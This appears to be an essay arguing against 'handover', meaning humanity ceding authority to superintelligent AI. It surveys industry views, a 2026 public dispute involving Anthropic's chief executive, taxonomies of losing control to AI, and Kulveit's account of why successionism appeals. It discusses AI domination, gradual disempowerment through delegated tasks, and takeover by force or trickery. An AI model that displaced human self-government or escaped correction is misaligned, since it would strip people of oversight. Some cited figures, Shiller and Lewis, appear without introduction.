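Being at peace with the end of humanity doesn't entitle a person to accept it on behalf of 8 billion others. Opponents from very different parts of American life have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. They include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

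A more common view in the industry is that humanity should survive but let AI run things, an outcome called handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule us all. He told Teslo he would prefer something else, but that he can't see any other option once superintelligence exists, and that this would be much better than everyone dying. Teslo also cites Scott Alexander, who wrote that if we were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, we might just ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She wonders how we could ever be satisfied of that, and where most people's consent would come in. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people who work on AI safety support handover.

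Being ruled is different from being replaced. Humans might live under a benevolent AI for millions of years, rich, healthy and as numerous as they liked. The AI would be our successor, but there would be no extinction of any kind. If everyone instead chose to have no children, humans might govern themselves until the last of them died. Someone who cares only about the survival of the species should prefer the benevolent AI, while someone who cares most about self-government might prefer the peaceful extinction.

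*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between several ways people could lose power to AI. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People ruled by a benevolent AI might be able to get almost anything they wanted for themselves and still be disenfranchised.

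In November 2026 the subject became a public quarrel. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She listed past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that people will want to give AI "life-critical" decisions. He had also said that in many cases we will want to stay in charge even if our decisions are worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that we should not accept handing society over to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency.

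Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

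Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have written that they support handover. But wanting AI to make some life-critical decisions is consistent with not wanting it to govern.

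Amodei's distinction is a good one, and Chin and colleagues help explain why by defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A self-driving car helps its passengers achieve a goal, but they still choose where to go. AI drives more safely than people, which is a good reason to let it drive but a poor reason to let it choose a whole society's goals.

However, handing over enough tasks can amount to handing over government. Suppose a city lets an AI time its traffic lights, then plan its police patrols, allocate its school places and draft its budget. After ten years the mayor may still have the legal power to overrule the AI but not know what would break if she did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also discusses, fears a similar outcome, in which nobody understands finance or politics any more. So it matters a great deal whether people can reverse a decision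 in practice as well as in law. A parliament could lend an AI some power for five years and then review the results. If it gave that power away permanently, it would also be deciding for people not yet born, which is what Lewis objected to.

Many in the industry may expect handover rather than favour it. Dean Ball, who leads a group at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, calls this expectation the silent consensus. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Resignation to handover is not consent to it, and can help bring it about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover, but thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right,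 anyone who insists on self-government has to oppose building superintelligence, and a promise to keep humans in charge afterwards is not enough.

### Whether the appeal of a belief counts against it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit traces the appeal of successionism to the strain of building a technology that one fears. In his account, people who build AI want to see themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will surpass everything they are proud of, and used to thinking that new technology makes life better. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes the strain and makes their work seem heroic. They could already find the ingredients for this belief in Moravec's talk of machines as our children, in campaigns against speciesism and in the idea that history has a direction.

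Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and explains how it spreads, though he says he thinks it is false and dangerous. One reader objected that it is bad form to analyse opponents' minds before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread.

If he is right about the psychology, we learn very little from the number of AI builders who believe in succession. Suppose that 30 per cent of them would believe it if it were false, because it is comforting, and 33 per cent would if it were true. Someone who began by thinking it 10 per cent likely, and then learned that about a third of AI builders believed it, should think it about 11 per cent likely. But the fact that the belief is comforting isn't evidence against it either, so we still have to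 judge Shiller's argument by its premises. The explanation does give people in the industry a reason to recheck an argument that makes them feel like heroes.

In an appendix, Kulveit also objects directly to replacing humanity. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would mainly happen through force or trickery. That is a serious objection to violent takeover and manipulation, but it wouldn't apply if everyone freely changed their minds. He also says that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. Many of those generations would also have felt betrayed by our religion and our marriages, so their disappointment can't settle what we should do.

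Kulveit's best objection is that successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, and then act as if they had proved that whatever succession happens if we do nothing will be good. He thinks a much wiser humanity might decide to hand over the world after careful thought, and that this would be very different from losing it to whichever machines won a race between companies. A person could accept everything Shiller says about the value of artificial lives and still want to stop that race.
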